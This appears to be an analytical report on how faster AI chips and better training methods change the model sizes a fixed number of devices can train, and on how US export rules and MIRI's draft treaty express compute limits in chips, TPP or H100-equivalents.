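C = 1,024 × 7,776,000 × 0.40 × peak throughput

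The table converts this compute into the size of a dense model in two ways. In the third column, the developer uses 20 tokens per parameter, so a larger model also trains on more text. In the last column, every model trains on 1.15 trillion tokens, the amount the V100 run would use.

| Chip | Training compute (FLOP) | Billion parameters at 20 tokens each | Trillion tokens at that size | Billion parameters with tokens fixed |
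|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 4.0 × 10²³ | 58 | 1.2 | 58 |
| A100 | 9.9 × 10²³ | 91 | 1.8 | 144 |
| H100 | 3.2 × 10²⁴ | 162 | 3.2 | 456 |
| Blackwell Ultra | 8.0 × 10²⁴ | 258 | 5.2 | 1,152 |
| Rubin | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 326 | 6.5 | 1,843 |

Replacing V100s with the same number of Blackwell Ultras increases compute 20-fold. The devices can then train a model 4.5 times as large if the amount of training text grows in proportion to the model, or 20 times as large if the amount of text stays the same.

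### Why size grows with the square root of compute

Twenty tokens per parameter is a rule of thumb from the Chinchilla scaling laws. For a model with N parameters, it gives:

C = 6 × N × 20N = 120N², so N = √(C / 120)

Doubling the size of a model doubles both the arithmetic per token and the number of training tokens, so training takes four times the compute. If chips get 44% faster each year, a fixed number of devices can train a model about 20% larger each year, and the size doubles every 3.8 years. If the number of tokens stayed fixed, the size would double every 1.9 years.

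The square root depends on the finding that parameters and text should grow at the same rate. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) explains that the 2020 scaling laws of Kaplan and colleagues had recommended adding less text than this as compute grew. Later research traced that advice to several flaws, including the small size of the models tested.

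The plan in the table's last column is less realistic because the 1.15-trillion-parameter model would be trained on only one token per parameter. By the Chinchilla laws, a smaller model trained on more text would perform better for the same compute. A developer that had run out of suitable text might still choose the larger model.

Most developers now train smaller models on more text instead, because small models are cheaper to run. Epoch AI's estimate of 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP for training Llama 3.1 405B implies about 40 tokens per parameter. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Dwarkesh Patel and Han, 2026) puts the most extreme leading models at up to 100 times the Chinchilla ratio, or about 2,000 tokens per parameter. At that ratio, the 1,024 Blackwell Ultras would train a model with only 26 billion parameters on 52 trillion tokens.

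Faster chips multiply the model size by 4.5 if the ratio of tokens to parameters stays fixed. But a developer who used 20 tokens per parameter on V100s and 2,000 on Blackwell Ultras would end up with a smaller model, with 26 billion parameters instead of 58 billion. Training compute is therefore a better measure than model size of how much more a developer can do with the same devices.

### What changes with mixture-of-experts models

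For an MoE model, the sizes in the table count only active parameters. With Beam's ratio of total to active parameters, a model with the 258 billion active parameters in the Blackwell Ultra row would have about 5.5 trillion in total.

Memory then matters more than it does for dense models. A model of that size has 88 TB of training state, and 1,024 Blackwell Ultras have 295 TB of memory. The same calculation for H100s gives 3.5 trillion parameters and 56 TB of state, but 1,024 H100s have only 82 TB of memory. Working data usually at least doubles the memory a run needs, so a developer using the H100s would have to use fewer experts, recompute activations or move some of the state to main memory.

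The model would also improve by less than its total size suggests. Based on earlier research, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that an MoE model performs as well as a dense one trained with about twice the compute. By the square-root rule, the 5.5-trillion-parameter model would then match a dense model of about 365 billion parameters. Lower utilisation could offset nearly all of that twofold advantage, because at Beam's 21% instead of 40%, the run would do 48% less arithmetic. However, Gundlach and colleagues did not test MoE models themselves, and they note that newer ways of scaling the number of experts may bring larger gains in larger runs.

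DeepSeek-V3 is a real case close to the example. Its final training run took 2.788 million GPU-hours on H800s, according to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*. A group of 1,024 H800s supplies 2.21 million GPU-hours in 90 days, so it could have done the whole run in about 113 days. At 40% utilisation, 1,024 V100s would have needed about two years.

### Adding FP8 and better utilisation

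The Blackwell Ultra row assumes a speed of 1,000 TFLOP/s per device. Nvidia's best GPT-3 results on H100s suggest how much faster Blackwell Ultra could train. Those runs reached 54% utilisation in BF16, and switching to FP8 made training 46% faster. The table assumes the same percentages for Blackwell Ultra.

| Setup | Speed per device (TFLOP/s) | Training compute (FLOP) | Billion parameters at 20 tokens each |
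|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 at 40% utilisation | 1,000 | 8.0 × 10²⁴ | 258 |
| BF16 at 54% utilisation | 1,350 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 299 |
| FP8 with the same tuning | 1,970 | 1.6 × 10²⁵ | 362 |

Together, the two changes nearly double the compute and make the model 1.4 times as large. Compared with the V100 run, the compute is 39 times as great and the model is 6.3 times as large. The final speed is 39% of the chip's FP8 peak, so the usual assumption of 40% is already optimistic for 8-bit training.

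Measured speeds on this generation of chips vary more widely. At the 470 TFLOP/s that Beam reached in steady running, the 1,024 devices could train a model with 177 billion active parameters. At Nvidia's record of 1,648 TFLOP/s with DeepSeek-V3, they could train one with 331 billion. The second speed is 3.5 times the first, but the second model is less than twice as large. An error in utilisation therefore affects an estimate of model size less than an estimate of the number of devices.

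### Reaching the same capability with less compute

All these calculations assume the same training methods. Better algorithms and data also let a developer reach a given level of capability with less compute. Researchers call the size of this reduction the compute efficiency gain. If a new method has a gain of 3, a developer can match the old model's test results with a third of the compute, and so with a third of the devices if nothing else changes.

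Separately from faster hardware, newer training methods get better performance from the same amount of compute. Repeating GPT-3's original training run always takes 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP, but OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, used about as much compute and did much better on MMLU. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho calculates from this example that efficiency improved two- to fivefold a year.

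Ho's best guess for all stages of training is about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between twofold and 50-fold. Other estimates range from less than twofold to 60-fold. The table shows what these rates would mean for a capability that takes 1,024 devices today.

| Yearly efficiency gain | Basis | Devices after a year, same chips | Devices after a year, 44% faster chips |
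|---|---|---|---|
| 1.57 | Small experiments with methods and data from 2019 to 2025 | 652 | 453 |
| 2.1 | Extrapolation from small experiments, 2012 to 2023 | 488 | 339 |
| 3 | Statistical model of published language models | 341 | 237 |
| 10 | Ho's best guess | 102 | 71 |
| 60 | Cheapest model at each capability level | 17 | 12 |

At most of these rates, better software reduces the number of devices needed more than faster chips do. But the uncertainty is so large that nobody can say whether a developer next year will need several hundred devices or a few dozen.

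Few models can be compared over long periods, because developers often keep training compute secret and models soon reach the top scores on benchmarks. One common method tracks the least compute any model has used to reach a given level of capability. With so few models, it can give absurd results. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the training compute. At that rate, efficiency would improve more than 200-million-fold a year.

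Statistical models avoid such jumps but depend on assumptions. The threefold estimate comes from an earlier study by Ho and others, which assumed that all developers have equally good methods at any one time. According to Ho, the economist Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption could make the estimated growth rate as much as nine times too high.

The estimate of 60-fold a year comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, by the AI safety research institute MIRI. It fitted a trend for each capability level, using only models that reached that level with less compute than any earlier model, then averaged the trends with subjective weights. The median trend was 16-fold a year.

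This method measures how quickly others can catch up, not how much the leading developers' methods improve. A developer can catch up by distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher" model. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. The 3% leaves out the compute used to train the teacher, and a count of the devices used for the small model would leave out the teacher's devices. Distillation also does not help a developer surpass the best existing model.

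*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) discusses three estimates of how long it takes for the compute needed for a capability to halve (8, 6 and 7½ months). It argues that the estimates measure different things, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

Gundlach and colleagues found that the Transformer's advantage over LSTMs, an older kind of language model, grew with the size of the training run. In their experiments, which used models of up to 29 million parameters, LSTMs needed 7.9 times as much compute as Transformers to reach a modest level of accuracy and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. Most later improvements to the Transformer gave small gains that did not grow with the size of the run.

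The researchers extrapolated these results to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the 2023 level on a trend line for notable models, and got a 3,360-fold gain since 2012. The move to Transformers accounted for a factor of 352 and the switch to the Chinchilla laws for another 3.7. But the LSTM experiments used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, under a hundred-thousandth of the 2023 level. An extrapolation that long could easily be wrong, and applying it to the 1,024 devices in the example, which supply at least 4 × 10²³ FLOP, would extend it further.

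If the result holds, past gains are a poor guide to future reductions in devices, because developers who already use Transformers cannot repeat the gain from switching to them. Measured against LSTMs, MoE Transformers appear to improve by 63% a year as developers scale them up, but their gain over dense Transformers stays at about twofold.

Patel and Han trained models with the published methods and public datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP per run, and scored each model on ten fairly easy tests. Better data reduced the compute needed for a given score 12-fold, and better training methods reduced it 3.7-fold. Together they reduced it 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years, far less than the 44-fold product of the separate gains.

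They expect their figures to understate total progress, because their runs were too small to show many of the benefits of newer methods. Some improvements, such as those that keep training stable, mainly make large runs possible. The experiment also left out synthetic data and reinforcement learning, which have driven much of the recent progress.

A rate of several-fold a year is plausible for the recent past, because quite different methods give rates in that range. The 60-fold rate is a poor basis for planning a leading run, since it partly reflects copying from better models. The experiments were more controlled, but their runs were at least tens of thousands of times smaller than the 1,024-device example.

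### Why frontier runs still use more devices

*AI training cluster sizes increased by more than 20x since 2016* (Rahman, 2024) compares the 800 GPUs that Google used in 2016 for a system that designs neural networks with the 16,384 H100s that trained Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, an increase of about 46% a year. By March 2025, xAI's Colossus cluster had 200,000 chips.

Epoch AI estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Faster chips alone could not have kept up, because chip speed, growing 44% a year, would take more than four years to increase fivefold. The largest training run in Epoch AI's published estimates, for Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Under the example's assumptions, repeating it in 90 days would take about 64,000 Blackwell Ultras.

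Pilz and colleagues attribute this growth to a cycle of investment. More computing power produced more capable models, which attracted users and then more money for computing power. A company in this position uses faster chips to train larger models, and also buys more of them.

In their data on the leading clusters from 2019 to early 2025, total 16-bit speed grew 2.5-fold a year. The number of chips and the speed of each chip contributed equally, each growing about 1.6-fold a year. For company-owned clusters, total speed grew 3.0-fold a year, counting each chip's speed in its fastest format of at least 8 bits. The length of training runs grew 1.4-fold a year. Multiplying these last two rates gives 4.2-fold, which matches their figure for yearly growth in the compute of the largest runs.

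The growth rate of chip numbers depends on the starting point. In January 2019, the US government's Summit supercomputer already had 27,648 V100s. From Summit to Colossus, the largest chip count grew only about 38% a year. Pilz and colleagues acknowledge that including systems from before 2019 would probably lower their rate. Summit was built for scientific research rather than large AI training runs, so the 1.6-fold rate better reflects what AI companies did.

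Cluster size also overstates the size of individual runs. Between 2019 and 2025, the largest company clusters had about ten times the speed that the largest known runs needed. Companies use the rest for experiments, smaller runs and serving users.

### Cluster growth in 2026

The computing capacity of the largest data centre has kept growing since Colossus. Epoch AI estimates that it has grown 3.3-fold a year since August 2024, doubling every seven months. The rate is uncertain because it comes from only ten observations, and several of those cover the same sites at different dates. When Epoch AI randomly varied the estimates for each site, most of the resulting rates were between 2.3-fold and 5.1-fold a year.

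Epoch AI measures capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would have the same peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic. By late November 2026, Epoch AI put the largest site, Colossus 2 in Memphis, at 1.475 million H100-equivalents. If the whole site uses GB200s and GB300s, which are each about 2.5 times as fast as an H100 in 8-bit arithmetic, it has only about 580,000 chips. That is close to the 550,000 planned for the site's first batch, according to TweakTown's article *Elon Musk*.

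These figures allow a rough update of the earlier breakdown:

| | Colossus, early 2025 | Colossus 2, November 2026 | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 200,000 | about 580,000 | 1.8-fold |
| H100-equivalents per chip | 1 | 2.5 | 1.7-fold |
| Total H100-equivalents | 200,000 | 1,475,000 | 3.1-fold |

The number of chips and their speed still contribute about equally, and both have grown slightly faster than before. The comparison covers only two sites and one change of chip generation, so the acceleration may not last. Epoch AI expects no data centre to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. It projects that two sites will have about 3.5 million H100-equivalents or more around the end of that year.

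A data centre is not necessarily one training cluster, because operators can divide it between users or run many jobs on it at once (Epoch AI, *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, 2026). Developers can also connect several sites for a single run, though this is still uncommon. Lee expects a Microsoft site in Wisconsin to be capable of more than 225 GPT-4-sized runs each month by the end of 2027, and that capacity could instead support a few much larger runs.

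According to Epoch AI, longer training times have provided about a third of the growth in compute since 2018, so the number of devices per run could grow even faster once runs stop getting longer.

### Wider access and a moving frontier

The same improvements help both small and large developers. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe two effects. The access effect is that more people can train a model with a given capability, because doing so costs less. The performance effect is that each developer can train a better model for the same money.

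In the 1,024-device example, counting only hardware improvements, about 51 Blackwell Ultras (fewer than one rack holds) could do the work of the 1,024 V100s in the same 90 days. A developer with 1,024 Blackwell Ultras could train a model 4.5 times as large in that time.

Pilz, Heim and Brown define efficiency in terms of money rather than devices, combining how much computation a dollar buys with how much capability that computation produces. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The number of devices can fall faster than the cost because newer chips are more expensive. Patel and Nishball estimate that a GB200 costs about 1.6 times as much as an H100. Since it is 2.5 times as fast at peak, it could reduce the device count by 60% but the cost by only 36%.

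The argument compares large developers, companies with moderate budgets, and individuals or academics with very little computing power. It first assumes that each group's spending stays constant and that all have the same access to better methods. The large developers reach a new capability first. As efficiency improves, the companies with moderate budgets reach it, and eventually the individuals and academics do too. By then the large developers have moved further ahead, so wider access does not by itself remove their lead.

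In practice, large developers have also increased their spending. Summit had 27 times as many devices as the developer in the example, Colossus had 195 times as many, and Colossus 2 has about 570 times as many. If both sides used the same chips, the square-root rule would let these clusters train models 5, 14 and 24 times as large, respectively. Private improvements in hardware or algorithms would widen the gap. Access to large developers' models can narrow it, especially when a developer publishes the parameters, because others then do not have to train the model themselves.

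Pilz, Heim and Brown are especially concerned about dangerous capabilities, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Large developers would probably encounter most of these capabilities first, which would give society some time to prepare before many others can reproduce them. Large developers might also use their better models for defence, such as by detecting attacks that use weaker models. But this may not work where attack is easier than defence. For example, a highly capable model for predicting protein structures might not find a cure for a toxin designed with a slightly weaker one.

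How long the lead matters depends on what extra performance is worth. In high-frequency trading, even a tiny advantage can be valuable. Software for reading handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so a better model brings little benefit and others can catch up.

A brief from the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy (2026) argues that something similar will happen more broadly. It predicts that "meek" models, trained with modest resources, will approach the best ones because each additional dollar of training compute improves performance less than the one before. Pilz, Heim and Brown also consider this possible if returns diminish quickly enough.

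New algorithms and better data may have opposite effects on the gap between large and small developers. Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest that large developers gain more from new algorithms, because the most important ones work better at larger scale. Patel and Han suspect that carefully selecting data helps small models more, since large models have enough capacity to learn from lower-quality text. Both findings come from very small experiments, so they do not settle whether the gap will narrow. The access effect is much better established, because it requires only that the cost of reaching a fixed level of capability falls, and every efficiency estimate in the table above implies that it does.

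## Rules and treaty proposals that set a limit in devices

Some governments and researchers want to limit how much AI computing power people can buy or use without oversight, partly because better hardware and methods are making capable models accessible to more people. News reports usually give these limits as a number of chips. Most of the rules and proposals instead use a unit of computing performance, so the number of chips that reaches a given limit falls with each faster generation.

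### TPP and H100-equivalents

US export rules measure a chip by its Total Processing Performance (TPP). Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, use the same measure in a draft treaty written at MIRI. They give the formula as:

TPP = 2 × dense MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate operations a chip performs per second, in trillions. Each consists of one multiplication and one addition, so the 2 in the TPP formula converts them into ordinary operations. The bit length is the length of the numbers the chip multiplies. An H100 performs 989 trillion ordinary operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or 15,824. The chip is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, but those are half as long, so its TPP is the same.

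An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one H100, however many chips supply it. Scher and colleagues define it as 989 TFLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic or a TPP of 15,824. The two definitions agree for the H100 but not for every later chip, because some short number formats on Nvidia's later chips gain speed by a larger factor than they lose bits. The table shows the TPP of four chips, calculated from their dense speeds.

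| Chip | TPP in BF16 | TPP in FP8 | TPP in FP4 | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,800 | 15,800 | – | 1 |
| GB200 | 40,000 | 40,000 | 40,000 | 2.5 |
| Blackwell Ultra | 40,000 | 40,000 | 60,000 | 2.5 or 3.8 |
| Rubin | 64,000 | 140,000 | 140,000 | 4.0 or 8.8 |

A Rubin counts as 4.0 H100-equivalents by 16-bit speed and 8.8 by its highest TPP. Epoch AI's estimates for data centres use 8-bit speed, which also gives 8.8. A limit in H100-equivalents therefore has to specify the number format, because a 16-bit count allows more than twice as many Rubins as an 8-bit count.

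### The AI Diffusion Rule

The best-known limits of this kind come from the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department's export control agency, issued it. The rule would have required a licence to export advanced AI chips anywhere in the world, with a broad exception for companies in 18 allied countries and territories. China, Russia and other restricted countries stayed under existing, stricter rules. For everyone else, the bureau set limits in TPP. It wanted clusters large enough to train the most advanced models to be in places with a low risk of diversion or misuse.

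| Limit | TPP (millions) | H100s | Rubins, by 16-bit TPP | Rubins, by highest TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One buyer per year, without a licence | 26.9 | 1,700 | 420 | 190 |
| One country, 2025 to 2027 | 790 | 49,900 | 12,300 | 5,600 |
| One approved data-centre company in one country, early 2025 | 633 | 40,000 | 9,900 | 4,500 |
| The same company in 2027 | 5,064 | 320,000 | 79,100 | 36,200 |

The H100 figures are so close to round numbers that officials probably chose a number of H100s first and then converted it to TPP. A country could double its limit by giving the US government assurances that it would protect the chips. Approved companies had their own limits, separate from the country's.

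Journalists and lawyers converted the limits back into numbers of chips. Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules* gives the first limit as 1,700 H100s or equivalent. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* puts the country limit at roughly 50,000 "high-end AI GPUs", and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) puts the highest company limit at 320,000 advanced GPUs. The last two do not name a chip, so anyone who now took "high-end" to mean a Rubin would overstate the country limit four- to ninefold.

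The bureau meant the licence-free amount to be well below what a developer needs to train the most advanced models. But 1,700 H800s, which have about the same peak speed as H100s, could have completed DeepSeek-V3's final training run in 68 days. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues still described V3 as near the state of the art.

The company limit rose in steps, growing eightfold from early 2025 to early 2027, or 2.8-fold a year. The bureau based it on the clusters it expected the largest models to need, and aimed to keep companies about 12 months behind. For the last quarter of 2026 the limit was about 270,000 H100s, while the largest data centre, Colossus 2, had 1.475 million H100-equivalents. At Epoch AI's estimated growth rate for the largest site, the limit would have been about 17 months behind. The bureau's forecast was not necessarily wrong, because a data centre can be larger than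 the cluster one model needs, but a schedule set three years ahead depends on such a forecast. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), officials set no limits beyond 2027 because security needs, geopolitics and the AI industry were all changing.

The rule never restricted anyone in practice. Mondaq's *Trump Administration Charts New Path On AI Export Controls* (2025) reports that on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would replace the rule and not enforce it.

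### The draft of early 2026

The first attempt at a replacement was short-lived. In March 2026, Bloomberg Government's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026) described a draft that would have required US permission for virtually all exports of AI accelerators. The draft would have given the US government broad control over whether other countries could build AI facilities, and on what terms.

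The terms depended on the size of the purchase. Tom's Hardware's *US govt revokes controversial AI hardware export rule* puts the lowest tier at up to 1,000 GB300s. An analysis from Fudan University extends this to "or chips with equivalent computing capacity" and describes the tier as a limited exemption for smaller buyers. Republic World (2026), citing a document that Reuters saw, reports that companies wanting up to 100,000 chips would have needed assurances between governments. For 200,000 or more, the Commerce Department considered requiring foreign countries to invest in US data centres or give security guarantees.

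The department withdrew the draft on 13 March, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026). An official said it had only ever been a draft.

Moving from 1,700 H100s to 1,000 GB300s looks like a stricter limit, but it would have allowed more computing:

| How the chips are compared | H100-equivalents in 1,000 GB300s | Relative to 1,700 H100s |
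|---|---|---|
| 16-bit speed, using Reflection's lower figure | 2,270 | 1.3 |
| 16-bit speed, using 2,500 TFLOP/s | 2,530 | 1.5 |
| TPP in BF16 or FP8 | 2,530 | 1.5 |
| TPP in FP4 | 3,790 | 2.2 |

The AI Diffusion Rule limited the total one buyer could receive in a year, while the draft limited shipments. Despite this difference, the number of chips allowed fell by 41% while the computing capacity allowed rose by at least a third.

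The higher tiers are harder to interpret because Reuters describes the devices only as "chips". If the draft refers to GB300s, 100,000 of them would equal between 253,000 and 379,000 H100s.

### The rule in force since November 2026

According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the bureau formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule in a new interim rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. The new rule also uses TPP, but it limits access to computing power rather than the number of chips a country can import. It is meant to control remote use of advanced chips by companies from China and other restricted countries.

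National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that exporters need a licence if they know their chips are going to a data centre that provides such a company with more than 12 million TPP. The limit applies anywhere in the world, to a single data centre or to several that share work. The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) reports that officials will decide on licences case by case. The bureau is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, so the final rule could use a different number.

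The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch, puts the limit at about 750 H100s or H200s. Dividing the limit in total processing performance (TPP) by the TPP of one H100 gives 758 H100s, which could repeat DeepSeek-V3's final training run in about five months. The same limit is equivalent to 300 Blackwell Ultras using their 16-bit TPP, or 200 using their highest TPP.

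Two racks of Rubins, with 144 GPUs in total, exceed the limit if their TPP is calculated in 8-bit arithmetic (20.2 million) but not in 16-bit arithmetic (9.2 million).

### Eight GPUs or sixteen

Proposals to prevent superintelligent AI set much lower limits. The 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that building such AI with anything like current methods would lead to human extinction. It suggests a limit of eight of the most advanced GPUs of 2024.

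A draft treaty on the website for *If Anyone Builds It* sets the limit at 16 H100-equivalents. A footnote to Article II describes this as twice the number the book called clearly safe, which implies that the book's eight GPUs were H100s. But the book specifies a year, 2024, rather than a chip, and the H100 dates from 2022. Nvidia's B200, from 2024, is 2.2 times as fast in 16-bit arithmetic. If the book meant B200s, its limit equals about 18 H100s, slightly more than the treaty's.

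Scher and colleagues' version, from November 2025, keeps the number 16. Anyone with a cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents would have to keep it in a declared facility that inspectors could visit. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, have fast links between their servers or work together on the same job. The treaty would also prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²² FLOP. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will to adopt the proposal.

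They also added a memory limit of 1,280 GB, the combined memory of 16 H100s. By the 16-byte rule, that is enough to hold the training state of an 80-billion-parameter model. The memory limit is often the stricter of the two. Sixteen A100s with 80 GB each reach it with less than a third of the permitted computing capacity. Five Blackwell Ultras exceed it, although their combined 16-bit speed is only that of about 13 H100s.

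### Why MIRI chose sixteen

The main reason is how long 16 H100s would take to reach the two training thresholds. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit arithmetic at 50% utilisation:

16 × 1,979 × 10¹² × 0.5 = 1.58 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s

At this speed, a run reaches 10²² FLOP in about 632,000 seconds, or 7.3 days. Reaching 10²⁴ FLOP takes a hundred times as long, or two years. People with unmonitored chips could therefore reach the level where monitoring begins, but reaching the level the treaty prohibits would be impractical.

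Scher and colleagues call 50% utilisation realistic but optimistic. Nvidia's best 8-bit result with GPT-3 on H100s was 39.5%, which would lengthen the two times to 9.3 days and 2.5 years. The argument is weaker for further training of existing models, because the treaty prohibits this above 10²³ FLOP, which 16 H100s would reach in 73 days at MIRI's assumed speed.

Epoch AI's 8.6-month bound on run length assumes rapid progress in chips and methods. If the treaty halted most of that progress, a two-year run would be easier to justify, so its length would also deter people less.

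MIRI had other reasons for the number:

- **Risk.** Scher and colleagues think that training on this scale probably poses minimal risk, provided that governments also restrict AI research.
- **Effect on individuals.** Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and few individuals own that many. The commentary on the book's website, If Anyone Builds It, adds that nobody would exceed the limit by accident with a few old games consoles.
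- **Enforcement.** Inspectors could easily find a data centre with 100,000 chips and probably one with 10,000. Their chances are unclear at 1,000, and finding clusters of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. A limit below 16 would be harder still to enforce.

Scher and colleagues present their numbers as best guesses and expect the limit might have to fall to eight. Under their treaty, a technical body would propose changes. Its director could make urgent changes immediately, but these would lapse after 30 days unless an executive council approved them. The council would initially consist of the United States and China, and either country could veto a change.

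### What a plain limit of sixteen devices would allow

Suppose a treaty instead allowed 16 accelerators of any kind. The training times in the table use MIRI's assumptions of 8-bit arithmetic and 50% utilisation.

| Sixteen devices | H100-equivalents by 16-bit speed | Time to 10²² FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years |
| Blackwell Ultra | 40 | 2.9 days | 9.5 months |
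| Rubin | 65 | 20 hours | 2.7 months |

Sixteen Blackwell Ultras do about 2.5 times the work of 16 H100s, which cuts the two-year run to less than ten months. With Rubins it would take less than three months, though developers may struggle to reach 50% of Rubin's very high peak 8-bit throughput. Four years of chip progress would thus remove most of the protection MIRI wanted from setting the limit at 16.

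If 16-bit speed keeps growing 36% a year, the time until one device matches 16 H100s is:

ln 16 / ln 1.36 = 9.0 years

That would be 2031, nine years after the H100 appeared. A plain limit of 16 devices would then allow as much computing power as 256 H100s, enough to reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 46 days.

A single package could reach MIRI's limit for a whole cluster, a TPP of 253,184, much earlier than that. Nvidia's leading chips have improved by about 44% a year, and at that rate the wait shortens to 7.6 years. By highest TPP, a Rubin already counts as 8.8 H100s. If the planned four-die Rubin Ultra doubles Rubin's speed in the short formats, one package will have a TPP of about 280,000, which is over the limit.

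### Which limits change as chips improve

How much a limit changes depends on its wording.

| What the text counts | Example | Effect of faster chips |
|---|---|---|
| Chips of any kind | 100,000 "chips" in the account of the 2026 draft | The same number allows more computing |
| Chips of a named generation | 1,000 GB300s, or eight of the most advanced GPUs of 2024 | Little change if regulators convert newer chips |
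| Performance | TPP in the US rules, H100-equivalents in MIRI's treaty | The same computing comes from fewer devices |
| A share of a total | 50% of a product's US shipments | No change in the share |

A limit stated as a plain number of devices allows more computing power with every gain in device speed. Such limits appear mostly in news reports and legal summaries, not in the texts of the rules, though the 2026 draft may be an exception, depending on how it defined a chip in its higher tiers. Naming a chip generation in the limit only partly prevents this, because someone still has to decide how many older chips a newer one equals. A GB300 could count as anywhere from 2.3 to 3.8 H100s.

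A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register sets its limit as a share. It makes licences for certain chip exports conditional on shipments of a product to China and Macau staying below half of those to US customers. Both counts are of the same chip, so no conversion is needed, but the amount of computing exported still rises as the product improves or sells better in the United States. The AI Diffusion Rule similarly limited some companies from allied countries to placing no more than 25% of their computing power outside those countries.

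As accelerators get faster, fewer devices are needed to reach a fixed performance limit. A server with eight H100s is at half of MIRI's limit of 16 H100-equivalents, while one with eight Blackwell Ultras has 20 H100-equivalents and exceeds it. If a dollar buys 1.35 times as much computing each year, the price of 16 H100-equivalents will fall from $500,000 to roughly $80,000 by 2031, and more small companies and individuals will own enough to need monitoring.

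The same thing has happened to the threshold that decides which chips US export rules cover. For most chips, the threshold is a TPP of 4,800, slightly below the A100's 4,992. Of the seven chips from 2024 compared earlier, only Meta's MTIA v2 falls below the threshold in 16-bit arithmetic.

Better training methods weaken all of these limits, including those set in performance units. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that compute efficiency triples each year, and conclude that the size of cluster that needs monitoring would fall just as quickly. On that trend, work that takes 16 H100-equivalents today would take about five after one year and about one after two and a half years. For this reason, their proposed treaty would restrict research into AI methods as well as the use of chips.

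## Ways to define a limit so that it keeps its meaning

Regulators who limit computing power usually want to control which models people can train, but the number of devices only partly determines that. The table shows which other factors each kind of limit corrects for.

| What the limit counts | Faster chips | Shorter number formats | Higher utilisation or goodput | Longer runs | Better algorithms |
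|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devices of any kind | No | No | No | No | No |
| A named chip | If regulators convert newer chips | No | No | No | No |
| Total performance | Yes | Partly | No | No | No |
| Performance plus memory or link speed | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | No |
| Total training compute | Yes | Depends on the counting rule | Yes | Yes | No |

A limit on total performance, such as one in TPP or H100-equivalents, accounts for newer chips by counting each chip according to its performance. Adding conditions on memory and the links between chips makes large models slower to train on the permitted chips, because developers must recompute activations or move data over slow connections. Training compute is the product of every factor in the device formula, so a limit on training compute accounts for changes in all of them.

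Limits that correct for more of the changes in hardware and infrastructure are harder to check. An inspector can count the devices in a room and look up their speeds, but needs records of a training run to know how much compute it used. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that none of the three jurisdictions it compares has an independent technical way to verify the compute that developers report.

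### What a performance limit leaves open

Suppose a rule sets a limit of 12 million TPP, or about 758 H100s. The table shows how much training those H100s could do at the speeds Nvidia's software reached with GPT-3 at the start and end of 2024.

| Setup | Length of run | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| BF16 at 34% utilisation | 30 days | 6.6 × 10²³ |
| BF16 at 54% utilisation | 30 days | 1.1 × 10²⁴ |
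| FP8 with the same tuning | 30 days | 1.5 × 10²⁴ |
| FP8 with the same tuning | 8.6 months | 1.3 × 10²⁵ |

Training compute rises 20-fold while TPP stays the same. Most of the increase comes from the longer run. If algorithms also became three times as efficient each year, a developer could match the last row's results a year later with a third of the compute.

### Counting operations in short formats

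A chip's TPP stays the same if its speed doubles each time the number of bits halves, as the H100's does. A developer who switches from 16 to 4 bits could therefore perform up to four times as many operations within the same TPP allowance. In Nvidia's test with an 8-billion-parameter model, the actual gain was 1.59-fold.

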